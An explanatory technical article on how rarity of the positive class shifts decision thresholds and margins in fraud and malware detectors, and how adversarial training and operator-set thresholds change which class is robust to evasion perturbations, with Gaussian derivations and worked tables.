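# How class imbalance changes which classes appear robust to adversarial perturbation in rare-positive detection

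## Rare-positive detectors and adversarial perturbation

A rare-positive detector is a classifier that looks for an uncommon kind of input, such as a fraudulent payment among honest ones or a malicious file among harmless ones. Someone trying to evade the detector can alter an input slightly until it gets through. A detector is robust to the extent that its decisions survive such alterations, and it can be more robust on one class than on the other. The rarity of positives can affect this difference by changing where the detector draws the line between the classes, and it can also distort the figures researchers use to report robustness.

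### One detector, two kinds of error

Our example is a bank that screens online applications for new accounts to detect fraud. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal et al., 2022) presents synthetic datasets modelled on one such bank's records. Each dataset contains a million applications with thirty fields, including income, employment status and whether the phone number is valid. The fraudsters impersonate a real person or invent one, open an account and quickly spend the credit that comes with it. About 1% of applications are fraudulent.

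That share is the *prevalence* of the positive class ("positive" means only that it is what the detector looks for). In the bank's records it varied from 0.85% to 1.5% by month, and in other kinds of fraud it is far lower. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EBA and ECB, the European Union's banking regulator and central bank, about 17.06 million of some 111.05 billion card payments in 2024 were fraudulent, or 0.015%. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments and 0.003% for the rest. The overall rate gives an *imbalance ratio* of roughly 6,500 honest card payments for each fraudulent one, compared with 99 honest applications for each fraudulent one at the bank. Test data need not match either figure. A public set of European card payments from 2013, which researchers still use, has 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, or 0.17%, more than ten times the EBA and ECB's rate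 for 2024.

The detector gives each application a *score* that rises with the suspicion of fraud, and the bank rejects every application whose score exceeds a *threshold*. A false positive is an honest applicant whom the bank turns away, and a false negative is a fraudster who gets an account. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Jesus and colleagues choose the threshold at which the detector flags 5% of honest applicants. They explain that clients in fraud detection typically impose such a limit because a wrongly accused customer may change banks. The threshold in use is the detector's *operating point*.

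At 1% prevalence, 1,000 of every 100,000 applications are fraudulent and 99,000 are honest. A false-positive rate of 5%, which the bank considers tolerable, turns away 4,950 honest applicants. If the detector catches half the frauds, it stops 500, so about nine in ten rejected applicants are honest. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never flagged anyone would be right almost 99% of the time, as *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) notes of similar account-opening data.

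When the score is an estimated probability of fraud, the threshold is rarely 0.5. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that a model trained almost entirely on honest transactions gives low scores to nearly everything, so operators set the threshold far below 0.5.

### What the attacker may change

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small, deliberate change to an input, meant to change the decision. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker modifies inputs to a finished detector. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. Evasion is older than deep learning; researchers had demonstrated it against linear spam filters by 2004.

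The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the L∞ norm, the attacker may change each field by up to ε independently of the others, while under the L2 norm, the straight-line length of the whole change may be at most ε. A budget of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the units.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial risk models, rescales each numerical column by its standard deviation and allows an L∞ budget of 0.1, so each numerical field can move by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. Many changes within that budget produce impossible records, such as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, or a loan instalment that does not match the amount, rate and term. The attacker also controls only some of the fields, since a borrower can misstate an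 income but cannot edit the credit bureau's file.

These restrictions can greatly increase or reduce the number of valid records that change the detector's decision. On a set of loans, an attack that ignored the rules produced an average of 3.7 such records, while one that obeyed the rules from the start and changed only fields a borrower could influence produced 2,832.3 at the same ε. On a set of online payments, restricting an already rule-abiding attack to the fields an attacker could plausibly control cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues count any record whose prediction changes, whichever class it belongs to, so we cannot tell from these totals which class was more vulnerable.

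The threshold also determines whether an attack succeeds. Cartella and colleagues found that standard attack software stopped as soon as the fraud score fell below 0.5. A detector with a threshold of 0.1 would still reject a transaction scored just below 0.5, even though the software had recorded it as a success.

### Robust risk and margin

The usual error rate is the share of inputs that a detector gets wrong. *Robust risk* extends this to inputs that an attacker could make it get wrong. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, write it as a sum over the classes, which for a detector with two classes comes to

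R(ε) = π · E₊(ε) + (1 − π) · E₋(ε)

Here π is the prevalence of positives. E₊(ε) is the share of positives that the detector misclassifies under at least one perturbation within the budget ε, and E₋(ε) is the same share for negatives. Both include inputs that the detector misclassifies without any perturbation, so at ε = 0 they equal the ordinary error rates for the two classes.

Label frequency affects R(ε) through the weights π and 1 − π. For an existing detector, E₊ and E₋ do not depend on π, so a month with twice as many frauds leaves the robust error on each class unchanged, provided the frauds themselves look the same. But a training procedure that searches for the detector with the lowest R(ε) has to trade one class's errors against the other's according to these weights. At 1% prevalence, one percentage point of robust error on honest applicants adds as much to R(ε) as 99 points on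 fraudulent ones. The procedure would therefore lower R(ε) even if it gave up 50 points of fraud detection to remove one point of error on honest applicants. Dobriban and colleagues prove, for two classes with normal distributions, that imbalance makes the detector with the lowest robust risk differ from the one with the lowest ordinary risk, because the best boundary moves.

*Class-wise robust accuracy* is one minus the robust error of a class. For the positives, it is also called *robust recall*. The *margin* of a correctly classified input is its distance to the nearest point where the decision changes, so the input withstands every perturbation smaller than its margin. Class-wise robust accuracy at ε is therefore the share of the class that the detector classifies correctly with a margin greater than ε.

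For a detector whose score is a weighted sum of the fields, one can write the margin of a detected fraud exactly:

margin = (score − threshold) / L

where L is the most that a change of size one can move the score. (Under the L2 norm L is the length of the weight vector; under L∞ it is the sum of the absolute weights.) If L is 4, a fraud that scores 2 above the threshold has a margin of 0.5. So a high score alone does not make a fraud hard to disguise, because a steep score can fall a long way on a small change.

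A class's robust accuracy starts at its ordinary accuracy and falls as the budget ε exceeds the margins of more examples. The detector's *robustness profile* is the set of these curves for both classes at several thresholds. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) plot a surface of this kind for one class, over budget and threshold, using guaranteed lower bounds on the margins. They compare it to the receiver operating characteristic, the standard curve of detection rate against false-positive rate.

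Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report two points on such a curve in *Foe for Fraud*. They trained a logistic regression, whose score is a weighted sum, on the 2013 card payments and attacked only the frauds it detected. Recall fell from 0.92 without an attack to 0.56 at ε = 2.2, while overall accuracy stayed at 0.99. The *attack success rate*, the share of initially detected frauds that evaded detection after the attack, was therefore about 39%, and 44% of all frauds went undetected.

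The attack used by Fok and colleagues takes a single step in the direction that most increases the detector's error. Testing one attack gives only an upper bound on robust recall, since a better attack might have made the detector miss more positives. The bound seems loose at large budgets, because recall stayed at 0.56 beyond ε = 2.2. Fok and colleagues suggest that very large changes may move a record to a region where they no longer affect its classification. That is hard to reconcile with a weighted-sum score, so the plateau is more likely due to the attack than to the detector. A larger budget can always push such a score lower unless something else limits the values of the fields.

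### Clean accuracy and changed populations

One logistic regression has a recall of 0.92 on clean inputs and 0.56 on adversarially perturbed inputs. Clean accuracy measures how many inputs fall on the correct side of the decision boundary. Robust accuracy also depends on how far they are from the boundary, so a detector can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

Robustness to perturbation is also separate from robustness to a changed data distribution. A perturbed input starts from a real example, moves by at most ε and keeps its true label, and the tester assumes the worst such move. When the distribution changes, the population itself is different, and new frauds can lie any distance from old ones. Jesus and colleagues built one of their datasets to show this, adding fields that helped to identify fraud only during the first six months. Detectors trained on the early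 months lost much of their performance on the later ones, even though no applications had been perturbed.

In practice, adversarial evasion and distribution shift overlap, because fraudsters who learn to evade a detector change the population of frauds it sees next. A fall in recall between spring and autumn therefore does not by itself measure the detector's margins, and a test with a fixed ε does not predict how well the detector will catch next year's fraud.

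### Attackers who want only false negatives

The formula for robust risk lets the attacker alter examples from both classes, but many real attackers have no interest in doing so. A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate mail and gains nothing by making legitimate mail look like spam. Pfrommer and colleagues find the same asymmetry in malware detection, the filtering of network traffic and insurance claims, and financial fraud. Cartella and colleagues define a successful attack as one that alters a real fraud the detector catches so that the detector passes it. Using a stand-in model they trained themselves, they achieved a 13.6% success rate against a deployed production system.

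Disease detection fits the pattern less well, since few patients have a reason to hide an illness from the detector. An attacker might also want false positives, for instance to have a rival's customers blocked or to overwhelm a review team with false alarms. That aim resembles what Vassilev and colleagues call an availability breakdown, though the methods they list for it are poisoning and attacks that use up computing resources, not evasion.

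Where the attacker wants only false negatives, honest inputs arrive unaltered and the relevant quantity is

π · E₊(ε) + (1 − π) · E₋(0)

The difference can be large. Suppose the bank's detector has a 5% false-positive rate and misses 70% of frauds under attack, and an attacker could also raise the false-positive rate to 12%. The two-sided robust risk is then 12.6%, and the one-sided risk is 5.7%. More than half of the two-sided figure comes from attacks that nobody has a motive to mount. For such a detector, it is more useful to report robust recall together with the ordinary false-positive rate.

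Robustness on the two classes also protects different people. Robust recall protects whoever bears the losses from fraud. In account opening that is the bank, according to Jesus and colleagues. In payments it is often the customer. The EBA and ECB report that customers bore 38% of losses from card fraud in 2024 and around 85% of losses from fraudulent credit transfers. Robustness on the negatives protects honest applicants from being refused, which is a serious harm where access to a bank account is a basic right, as in the European Union. An average over the two classes hides who bears the errors, and at 1% prevalence it almost entirely reflects robustness on the honest majority.

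There is some evidence that rare classes do worse under attack. On a version of the CIFAR-10 image collection with very unequal class sizes, *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 34.78% over all classes and 25.04% over the rare ones, even with a training method designed to help them. Part of that gap existed before any attack, since clean accuracy was 68.27% over all classes and 62.01% over the rare ones. The first question is therefore why rare positives might get smaller margins, and how much of the effect is due to rarity and how much to the positives being harder to recognise. The second is how the choice of metric, threshold or attack can hide or exaggerate a gap between classes. The third is what each class gains or loses when an operator moves the threshold, gives the rare class more weight in training, or adjusts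 the training perturbations class by class, as *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) proposes.

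## How class frequency moves the decision boundary

Training to minimise total error favours the common class, so the decision boundary ends up closer to the rare positives than to the negatives, leaving the positives with smaller margins. For two normal distributions, a short formula gives the distance the boundary moves.

### The threshold with the lowest total error

Dobriban and colleagues prove their two-class results for a model in which each input is a list of measurements. Positives follow a normal distribution centred on a point μ, and negatives follow one centred on −μ, both with a variance of 1 in every direction. A share π of all inputs are positives.

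Since the clouds differ only in where they lie, the one useful fact about an input is its position along the straight line through the two centres. Call that position x and measure it from the midpoint, with the positives' side counting as greater than zero. The positives have an average x of ‖μ‖, the length of μ, and the negatives have an average of −‖μ‖. A detector can use x as its score and flag every input whose x exceeds a threshold c. Its total error rate is

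error(c) = π · Φ(c − ‖μ‖) + (1 − π) · Φ(−c − ‖μ‖)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. The term with π is for positives that fall below the threshold, and the term with 1 − π is for negatives that fall above it.

Now raise c by a tiny amount. Negatives at that position stop causing false alarms, and positives at that position become misses. The total error falls as long as more negatives than positives lie at c. At the midpoint, the two bell curves have the same height, so with 99 negatives for each positive, the first small step removes 99 false alarms for every extra miss. Each further step towards the positives meets fewer negatives and more positives. The total error is lowest where the two numbers are equal:

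π · φ(c − ‖μ‖) = (1 − π) · φ(c + ‖μ‖)

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve, which is proportional to e^(−z²/2). When we divide φ(c − ‖μ‖) by φ(c + ‖μ‖), the squared terms cancel and leave e^(2‖μ‖c). The condition becomes e^(2‖μ‖c) = (1 − π)/π, and taking logarithms gives

c = q / (2‖μ‖), where q = ln((1 − π)/π)

So q is the logarithm of the imbalance ratio. It is zero when the classes are equally common and grows slowly as positives become rarer. Every tenfold fall in prevalence moves the threshold by roughly the same distance.

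### The Gaussian example

Let ‖μ‖ be 2, so that the centres are four standard deviations apart, and let the attacker change an input by up to ε = 0.5 in the L2 norm. The attacker does best by pushing the input straight towards the threshold, so an input withstands the attack if it lies on the correct side by more than 0.5. As Dobriban and colleagues note, this changes both error rates exactly as moving each centre 0.5 towards the other would.

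When the classes are equally frequent, q and the threshold are both 0. In both classes, clean accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7% and robust accuracy is Φ(2 − 0.5) = 93.3%.

With 1% positives, q = ln(99) = 4.595, and the threshold is 4.595 / 4 = 1.149. The positives' centre is now 2 − 1.149 = 0.851 from the threshold, and the negatives' centre is 2 + 1.149 = 3.149 from it. The accuracies follow:

- Positives, clean: Φ(0.851) = 80.3%
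- Negatives, clean: Φ(3.149) = 99.9%
- Positives, robust: Φ(0.851 − 0.5) = Φ(0.351) = 63.7%
- Negatives, robust: Φ(3.149 − 0.5) = Φ(2.649) = 99.6%

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1.149 reduces total error. Out of 100,000 inputs, a threshold of 0 would produce about 23 misses and 2,252 false alarms, while a threshold of 1.149 would produce about 197 misses and 81 false alarms. Overall accuracy rises from 97.7% to 99.7%. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) point out in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* that the best achievable accuracy in such a model is always lowest when the classes are balanced. A developer who watched only overall accuracy would see an improvement while recall fell by 17 points.

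Robust recall falls further, by almost 30 points compared with equal classes. About 17 of those points are positives that the detector now misses without any attack, and the other 12 arise because the attack does more damage. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1.149 puts it in a denser part of the positives' distribution, so the share of positives within 0.5 of it on the correct side rises from 4.4% to 16.5%. The attack success rate rises from 4.5% to 20.6% for positives and falls to 0.3% for negatives.

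Class frequency alone creates this gap. The two classes are mirror images about the midpoint of the line, so neither is harder to recognise. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) also gives both classes the same spread to study imbalance. An earlier model that it cites gave them different spreads, which made one class harder to recognise than the other.

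The same arithmetic at other prevalences gives the following figures.

| Share of positives | Threshold | Clean accuracy, positives | Clean accuracy, negatives | Robust accuracy, positives | Robust accuracy, negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 0.55 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 82.9% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 1.15 | 80.3% | 99.9% | 63.7% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.73 | 60.8% | 99.99% | 41.0% | 99.9% |

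At 0.015%, the share of fraud that the EBA and ECB report for European card payments, the threshold would be about 2.2. That is beyond the positives' own centre, and the detector would miss 58% of them with no attacker involved. (The threshold with the lowest robust risk is farther still towards the positives, but ordinary training does not aim for it.)

### Prevalence in training and in testing

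The threshold moves with π, the share of positives in the training data. Changing the share in the test data does not change a trained detector's accuracy on each class.

Experiments with Android malware show the two effects separately. *TESSERACT* (2024) uses 259,230 apps, about 10% of them malware, and trains detectors on apps from 2014 to classify apps from 2015 to 2018. One detector, Drebin, is a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a straight boundary. As the malware share in the training set rises from 10% to 90%, the boundary moves towards the harmless apps, so recall rises and precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) falls. Removing harmless apps from the test set instead leaves recall about the same and raises precision. With the same detector, Drebin's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises from 0.47 when 10% of the test set is malware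 to 0.53 when 90% is.

These tests did not include perturbed malware, so they confirm that the boundary moves but do not measure the effect on margins. In the Gaussian example only the boundary's position can change, but retraining an actual detector can also change its direction.

A developer who trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives but deploys at 1% prevalence has the opposite mismatch. The threshold stays at the midpoint and recall stays high, but the detector's probabilities are wrong for the deployment population. Elkan (2001) shows how to correct them in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, provided each class looks the same as it did in training. An input with a 99% probability of being positive when the classes are equal has odds of 99 to 1. At 1% prevalence, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, so the probability falls to 50%.

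The derivation also assumes that all errors cost the same, that the classes overlap and that training sets the threshold. Many real detectors break at least one of these assumptions, and the consequences for the rare class are quite different depending on which one they break.

### When errors have different costs

Standard learning algorithms, Elkan notes, produce classifiers that maximise accuracy, which amounts to calling an input positive when its probability of being positive exceeds 0.5. In the Gaussian example, an input at the threshold of 1.149 has exactly that probability. If a miss costs r times as much as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

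c = (q − ln r) / (2‖μ‖)

At r = 99, the cost of a miss cancels the rarity of positives and the threshold returns to 0.

Elkan's credit card example suggests how large r might be. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. For a $1,000 payment, the right decision is therefore worth $1,020 more than the wrong one if the payment is fraudulent, and $40 more if it is legitimate. That makes r equal to 25.5, and the bank should refuse any such payment with more than about a 3.8% chance of fraud. With this r and 1% positives, the threshold in the Gaussian example is 0.34 and recall is 95.2%. Robust recall is 87.7%, compared with 63.7% when all errors cost the same.

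Prevalence still affects the threshold when costs are unequal, because q remains in the formula. If positives become ten times rarer and r stays at 25.5, the threshold rises from 0.34 to 0.92.

Rarity affects some algorithms much more than the formula suggests. C4.5, a standard method for building decision trees, first grows a tree and then prunes branches that do not seem to reduce error. Elkan reports that class frequencies have little effect on how the tree grows. He also reports that when all classes except one are rare, pruning often reduces the tree to a single node that assigns every input to the common class. Robust accuracy is then 100% for negatives and zero for positives.

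### When the classes barely overlap

The boundary's shift, q/(2‖μ‖), shrinks as the classes move apart, and the positives lie farther from the boundary on average. With 1% positives and the same budget of 0.5, robust recall is 3.6% when ‖μ‖ is 1, 63.7% when it is 2, and 95.9% when it is 3. With equally frequent classes, it would be 69.1%, 93.3% and 99.4%. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result about ordinary error rates. When the imbalance is large enough, the gap between the two classes' error rates is wider for poorly separated classes than for well separated ones.

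The number of examples in each class may stop mattering when the model can classify every training example correctly, because there are then no errors in one class to trade against errors in the other. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that logistic regression, trained for long enough on such data without a penalty on large weights, converges to the max-margin separator, the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This boundary depends only on the locations of the examples, so copying every positive 99 times would not move it.

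Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether the same holds for neural networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 images of each and multiplied one class's training loss by factors as small as 1/256, which has the same effect on the loss as making that class rarer without moving any examples. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had gone. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. (The comparison is slightly generous, because each weighted model's prediction was a majority vote over nine runs, and such votes vary less than single runs.)

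The effect disappeared even when Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of the training images, so that the true classes overlapped. The effect therefore depends on whether the model can fit its training set, which a large network can often do even when the classes overlap in the population. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) finds that the effect also fades on separable artificial data and on CIFAR-10 images.

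Rarity still affects large networks. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples of one class instead of lowering its weight, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Removing examples changes which ones lie nearest to the boundary, so the boundary can move toward a class with few training examples even though the class's share of the data no longer matters in itself.

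Training for many networks also ends well before the class weights lose their influence. Byrd and Lipton adapted BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. BERT usually gets three or four passes through the data for such a task, but the versions with the heaviest class weights took more than 100 to settle. In their experiments, a penalty on large network parameters also preserved some of the class weights' effect, though the 2025 study found that it did not for imbalanced classes.

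A logistic regression with thirty fields and a million account applications is very unlikely to separate the classes perfectly, so the Gaussian formula is the better guide. For a large network trained until it makes no errors on its training set, where the rare examples lie probably matters more than what share of the data they make up.

### When an operator sets the threshold

The bank that Jesus and colleagues describe sets its threshold by a 5% false-positive rate, not by total error. In the Gaussian example, a false-positive rate of α requires Φ(−c − ‖μ‖) = α, so the threshold is

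c = z − ‖μ‖

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Robust recall is then Φ(2‖μ‖ − z − ε). Neither expression contains π. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) derive the same contrast in *Neyman-Pearson classification* for normal classes that share any one shape: the threshold with the lowest total error depends on the class shares, but the threshold that respects a limit on one class's error rate does not.

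For α = 5%, z is 1.645 and the threshold is −0.355, on the negatives' side of the midpoint. An attack reduces the share of positives the detector catches from 99.1% to 96.8%, and the share of negatives it correctly passes from 95% to 87.4%. Negatives, the common class, are now less robust than positives. These figures are the same whether positives make up half of the inputs or one in a thousand.

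Tightening the false-positive limit to 0.1% reverses the order again: the threshold is 1.09, recall is 81.9% and robust recall is 65.9%. These values are close to those from error-minimising training at 1% prevalence, but here they would be the same if the classes were equally common. A small margin for positives is therefore not by itself evidence that rarity has moved the boundary.

Prevalence drops out because it changes only the detector's threshold on the score, not how the score ranks inputs. In the Gaussian example, the log-odds that an input is positive are 2‖μ‖x − q, or 4x − 4.6 at 1% prevalence. Making positives rarer lowers the log-odds of every input by the same amount. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) models rarity the same way, with a constant term that falls without limit while the weights on the fields stay fixed. It also assumes that the number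 of positives grows with the dataset, even as their share shrinks.

The ranking can change if the model is too simple for the data. Byrd and Lipton give the example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. The line must be wrong somewhere, and the weight on each example helps determine where. A fraud model that is too simple might fit the legitimate majority well but rank frauds poorly, and choosing a threshold to hold the false-positive rate fixed would not correct the ranking.

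Having few positives can also make the threshold hard to estimate. In medicine, an operator who wants to limit missed cases has to set the threshold from positive examples. Tong and colleagues note that an earlier distribution-free method needs at least 59 examples of a class, beyond those used for training, to keep that class's error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. One lung cancer dataset has only 31 patients with the rarer type. A bank that limits false positives doesn't have this problem, since it sets the threshold from honest applicants.

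The choice of false-positive limit may also depend on prevalence. At 1% prevalence, a limit of 0.1% would cut the bank's wrongful refusals from 4,950 to 99 per 100,000 applications. If an operator tightens the limit because frauds are too rare to justify so many refusals, the threshold moves towards the positives, much as it would have if the model had been trained to minimise error.

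## Why adversarial training can widen the gap

*Adversarial training* aims for low robust risk rather than a low ordinary error rate. An attack searches for the most harmful perturbation of each training example, and the model learns from the perturbed version under the original label. This usually raises robust accuracy over the data as a whole. When one class is rare, it can also push the decision boundary even closer to that class, sometimes leaving it less robust than ordinary training would.

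### The threshold with the lowest robust risk

Dobriban and colleagues work out which detector has the lowest robust risk for their two normally distributed classes, under an L2 budget ε smaller than ‖μ‖. (With a larger budget, no detector can usefully separate the classes.) Like the best ordinary detector, it compares the position x with a threshold, but the threshold is now

c = q / (2(‖μ‖ − ε))

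instead of q/(2‖μ‖). The best robust detector is thus the best ordinary detector for two classes whose centres each lie ε closer to the midpoint. Equivalently, one can leave the centres alone and multiply q, the logarithm of the imbalance ratio, by 1/(1 − ε/‖μ‖). In the Gaussian example this factor is 1/0.75, which raises q from 4.595 to 6.127, the logarithm of 458. Adversarial training with 99 negatives per positive therefore puts the threshold where ordinary training would put it with 458 negatives per positive.

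For clean inputs, the best detector picks whichever class is more common at each point. This rule does not work for robust risk, because the decision at one point also affects every example within ε of it. Dobriban and colleagues therefore begin their proof by showing that no curved or fragmented boundary has lower robust risk than a straight one.

A detector misses the positives that fall in the region it calls negative, and under attack it also misses the positives within ε of that region. Of all regions that contain the same share of a normal distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least when extended by ε in every direction, a result called Gaussian isoperimetry. Replacing the region the detector calls negative with a half-space that holds the same share of positives therefore leaves the clean misses unchanged and cannot increase the misses under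 attack. The same replacement works for the region the detector calls positive, using the distribution of negatives.

The two half-spaces must still form a single detector. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, implies that the first half-space contains at least as many negatives as the region it replaced, so the two half-spaces leave no gap between them. If they overlap, shrinking them until they just meet can only reduce the errors. So for every detector, however complex, some detector with a straight boundary has clean and robust risks that are no higher.

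The second part is to find the threshold. When the boundary is straight, an attack has the same effect on the error rates as moving each centre ε closer to the midpoint, so the derivation of the ordinary threshold applies with ‖μ‖ − ε in place of ‖μ‖.

One detector can minimise both the ordinary and the robust risk only when the classes are equally common, and more data or a larger network would not change that. This matters even when the imbalance is moderate. In an example from Dobriban and colleagues with 20% positives, ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, minimising the robust risk instead of the ordinary risk doubles the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39, which is beyond the centre of the positive class. Clean recall falls from 62% to 35%.

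### Lower robust recall with higher robust accuracy

In the Gaussian example, the threshold moves from 1.149 to 4.595/3 = 1.532. Robust recall falls from 63.7% to 48.7%, while overall robust accuracy rises from 99.2% to 99.4%.

Both changes happen because the attack brings the two classes closer together. At the old threshold of 1.149, the densities of clean negatives and clean positives were equal. After the attack shifts both classes, there are about 3.15 negatives for each positive at that threshold. Moving the threshold slightly towards the positives therefore prevents about three errors on negatives for each error it adds on positives, and moving it further keeps reducing total errors until it reaches 1.532. Out of 100,000 inputs under attack, errors on negatives fall from about 400 to 120, and errors on positives rise from 363 to 513. Total errors fall by 130, so robust risk improves.

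Clean recall also falls from 80.3% to 68.0%, and total clean errors rise from 278 to about 340 per 100,000. Moving the threshold between 1.149 and 1.532 reduces either clean errors or errors under attack but increases the other. Any threshold outside that range produces more errors of both kinds than one of the range's endpoints.

The effect grows quickly with the budget. In the table below, the ordinary detector keeps its threshold of 1.149, and the robust detector uses the best threshold for each budget.

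| Budget ε | Robust detector's threshold | Robust recall, ordinary detector | Robust recall, robust detector | Overall robust accuracy, ordinary detector | Overall robust accuracy, robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.31 | 72.6% | 66.9% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.53 | 63.7% | 48.7% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 2.30 | 44.1% | 9.7% | 97.9% | 99.0% |

At a budget of 1, the robust detector's overall accuracy is barely higher than that of a detector that never flags anything.

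Two features of the example limit how far this result applies to real detectors. First, robust training changes only the threshold, so both detectors rank inputs identically. An operator who then sets the threshold by a false-positive rate, as the bank does, would get the same detector either way.

The other is that the attacker perturbs both classes. If only the positives change, as in most fraud, the threshold with the lowest risk is

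c = q / (2‖μ‖ − ε) − ε/2

which is 1.063 in the Gaussian example. That is slightly below the ordinary threshold, and robust recall rises to 66.9%. So here the positives lose recall because training defends the negatives against attacks that few people have a reason to make. (With more than about 1,100 negatives per positive, even the one-sided threshold would be closer to the positives than the ordinary one.)

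### A class that disappears

With three classes, the best robust detector may never predict one of them. Dobriban and colleagues consider three normal distributions in a row, with 35% of inputs in each outer class and 30% in the middle one. The best ordinary detector predicts the middle class for inputs in an interval around that class's centre. They show a case in which a detector that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust risk.

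Suppose the class centres are at −2, 0 and 2, each class has a variance of 1, and the perturbation budget is 0.5. On clean inputs, the best detector that keeps the middle class has an error rate of 20.5%, compared with 31.6% for the best one that drops it. Under attack, dropping the middle class gives the lower error rate, 34.7% compared with at least 39.8% for keeping it.

The middle class is only slightly less common than the others, but an attacker can push its members out of their interval on either side. If the interval is narrower than 2ε, every point in it lies within ε of an edge, so an attacker can cause every member of the class to be misclassified. The interval then only adds errors on the outer classes, and removing it lowers the robust risk. In the best robust detector of this form, the interval is therefore either absent or wider than 2ε. A tiny change in class shares can make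 it disappear abruptly, which cannot happen in the best ordinary detector.

Two-class detectors have no such jump. The positives' share of correct decisions shrinks gradually as they become rarer or the budget grows.

### Changes of direction and norm

In the Gaussian example, every direction is equally noisy and the attacker has an L2 budget, so robust training doesn't change how the fields are weighted. Under an L∞ budget, it often does. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu et al.) separates the effect of the new weights from that of the threshold. Its analysis allows many kinds of budget, as well as correlated fields, provided both classes have the same spread and correlations.

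A detector with a straight boundary scores inputs along one direction, set by its weights. Let d be half the distance between the class centres along that direction, in standard deviations. Let s be the distance that remains between the centres after the attacker has pushed both classes as far towards each other as the budget allows. If R is the imbalance ratio, the clean errors of the best robust detector are

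rare-class error = Φ(−d + ln R / s)

common-class error = Φ(−d − ln R / s)

The same formulas apply to the best ordinary detector, for which s is simply 2d because there is no attack to allow for.

Robust training can affect both terms. If it changes the direction, d shrinks and both classes lose clean accuracy. It also reduces s, so ln R / s grows, which raises the rare class's error and lowers the common class's error. Hu and colleagues call this second effect a reduction of norm, because s is the length of a vector in their derivation. They prove that the two effects together always widen the gap in clean accuracy when R is greater than 1. The widening increases with R as long as the rare class's error is at most 50%. In the Gaussian example, only the norm changes, with s falling from 4 to 3 while d stays at 2.

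One worked example has 52 fields, each with a variance of 1. Four strong fields average 1 for positives and −1 for negatives, and the other 48, which are weak, average 0.5 and −0.5. There are e² ≈ 7.4 negatives per positive, and the attacker can change every field by up to 0.75.

The ordinary detector uses all the fields because the many weak ones together provide useful evidence, and its d is √(4 × 1² + 48 × 0.5²) = 4. An attack can lower a weak field's average for positives from 0.5 to −0.25, which points to the wrong class. The best robust detector therefore uses only the four strong fields, which reduces d to 2. The attack also cuts the strong fields' average from 1 to 0.25, so s falls from 8 to 1 and ln R / s rises from 0.25 to 2.

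| Detector | Clean error, rare class | Clean error, common class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.009% | 0.001% |
| New direction, old value of ln R / s | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Robust | 50% | 0.003% |

Changing the direction harms both classes. Reducing the norm then undoes almost all the harm to the common class but makes the rare class's error more than ten times larger.

The theorem concerns clean accuracy, and Hu and colleagues do not analyze robust accuracy, but we can calculate it from the same setup. Under attack, the ordinary detector correctly classifies only 6.7% of positives and 15.9% of negatives. The robust detector raises accuracy on negatives to 99.4%, but accuracy on positives stays at 6.7%, and its clean recall on positives is half that of the ordinary detector.

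That exact tie depends on the imbalance ratio. With two negatives per positive, robust training would raise robust recall from 9.1% to 42.3%, but with twenty, it would lower robust recall from 5.2% to 0.6%. Ignoring fragile fields helps the rare class, while the threshold shift hurts it, and the shift grows with ln R. Adversarial training can therefore make a moderately uncommon class more robust and a very rare one less robust, even when nothing else changes.

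### Data with heavy tails

These results depend on how quickly the normal distribution thins out away from its centre. Far enough out on the positives' side, an input is so much more likely to come from the positive distribution than the negative one that this outweighs any given class imbalance. Hu and colleagues also study the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. Two Cauchy curves become almost equally high far from their centres, which limits how strongly any measurement can favour the positives.

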